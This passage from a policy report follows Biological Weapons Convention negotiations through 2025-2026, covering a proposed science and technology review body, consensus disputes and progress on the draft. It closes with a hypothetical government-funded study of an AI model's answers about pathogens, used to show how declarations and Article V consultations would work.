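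It also agreed that afternoon on a paragraph about the yearly declarations, which is meant to balance proposals for changing the forms with proposals for voluntary transparency. The October 2025 draft called for a review of the declarations every five years, starting at the 2027 conference. If that provision stays in the text, a government could propose a question about AI evaluations at the review without waiting for a verification system.

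### The proposed science advisory body

The draft would also create a permanent mechanism to review science and technology. According to CBW Events, the mechanism's Review Group would report to States Parties every year and give each Review Conference a five-year compilation. Experts would serve in a personal capacity, and temporary working groups could study particular subjects for a fixed period. AI would be an obvious subject for one of these groups, since the States Parties have never had a standing body to advise them on what biological design tools can do.

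Delegations had settled much of this text by August, but they had not agreed on how to describe the regional and gender balance of the experts, or on what should happen to an expert who concealed a conflict of interest. The role of consensus was even harder to settle. According to a United Nations transcript of the closing meeting, Russia insisted that a whole paragraph stay in brackets because it was linked to that question. If every finding needed consensus, one government could keep a sentence it disliked about AI out of a report.

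### From half a draft to the December session

Agreement on the text grew quickly once delegations began to approve it paragraph by paragraph. CBW Events (2025) records that delegations had agreed about half the draft when the December 2025 session ended without a final report. The share was about 70 per cent by 11 February, according to CBW Events (2026), and after the August session 93.5 per cent had at least informal agreement. These percentages measure the amount of text, not its difficulty, and some of the oldest disputes remained unresolved.

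Iran and Russia raised most of the objections in recent sessions, and their ministers agreed shortly before the August meeting to cooperate more closely on the Convention. The United States also withheld agreement on several points. Any one of these governments can block adoption of the report.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have privately wondered about moving the work to another forum, and CBW Events suggests that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be the obvious choice. That would help with investigating attacks, but because the Protocol bans only the use of weapons, it would be no better a forum for a dispute about research.

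The final session opened on 7 December 2026 without agreement on the report. In a video message, António Guterres urged delegations to reach consensus that week so that the 2027 conference could act "without delay", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He also warned that technology was advancing faster than institutions' ability to govern it.

Even if delegations adopt the whole package, it will not settle how to judge AI research. The agreed topics repeat the categories of Article I, so the new group would face the same uncertainty about when research becomes development and whether software can be equipment. The draft on compliance also does not define when publishing a result amounts to assistance. The science body could improve the debate by explaining what a model can do, but its experts would have no authority to interpret the treaty. The States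 Parties would need an additional understanding for that interpretation, and they could adopt one at the 2027 conference without waiting for a verification system.

### The government's money in the example project

The university team's study could become an international issue because a government AI institute partly funds it. An accuser could describe it, accurately on each point, as a state-funded project that trains novices to work with viruses, questions a model about weapons pathogens and keeps the answers secret.

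The government probably does not have to declare the grant, as long as the institute is a civilian body outside the national biodefence programme. If the money came from a biodefence budget, the grant would belong in the description of the programme and its contractors. In either case, a short voluntary entry would be sensible. It could include the names of the university and the funder, a note that the laboratory work uses a harmless virus, and a reference to the paper.

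If another State Party asked about the study under Article V, the government would have to respond, since the university is not a party to the Convention. The government could supply the grant agreement, the ethics approval, the team's release plan and an inventory of the biological materials. Together these would show that the project held no dangerous pathogen and had a research purpose from the start.

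The withheld answers would be harder to deal with. Giving them to the suspicious government might satisfy it, but could also provide technical help to a state whose own intentions were unclear, and might require an export licence. It would be better to let an independent expert acceptable to both governments read the answers under supervision and confirm that they matched the published description. The suspicious government could still remain unconvinced, and the Convention would not oblige it to withdraw the accusation.
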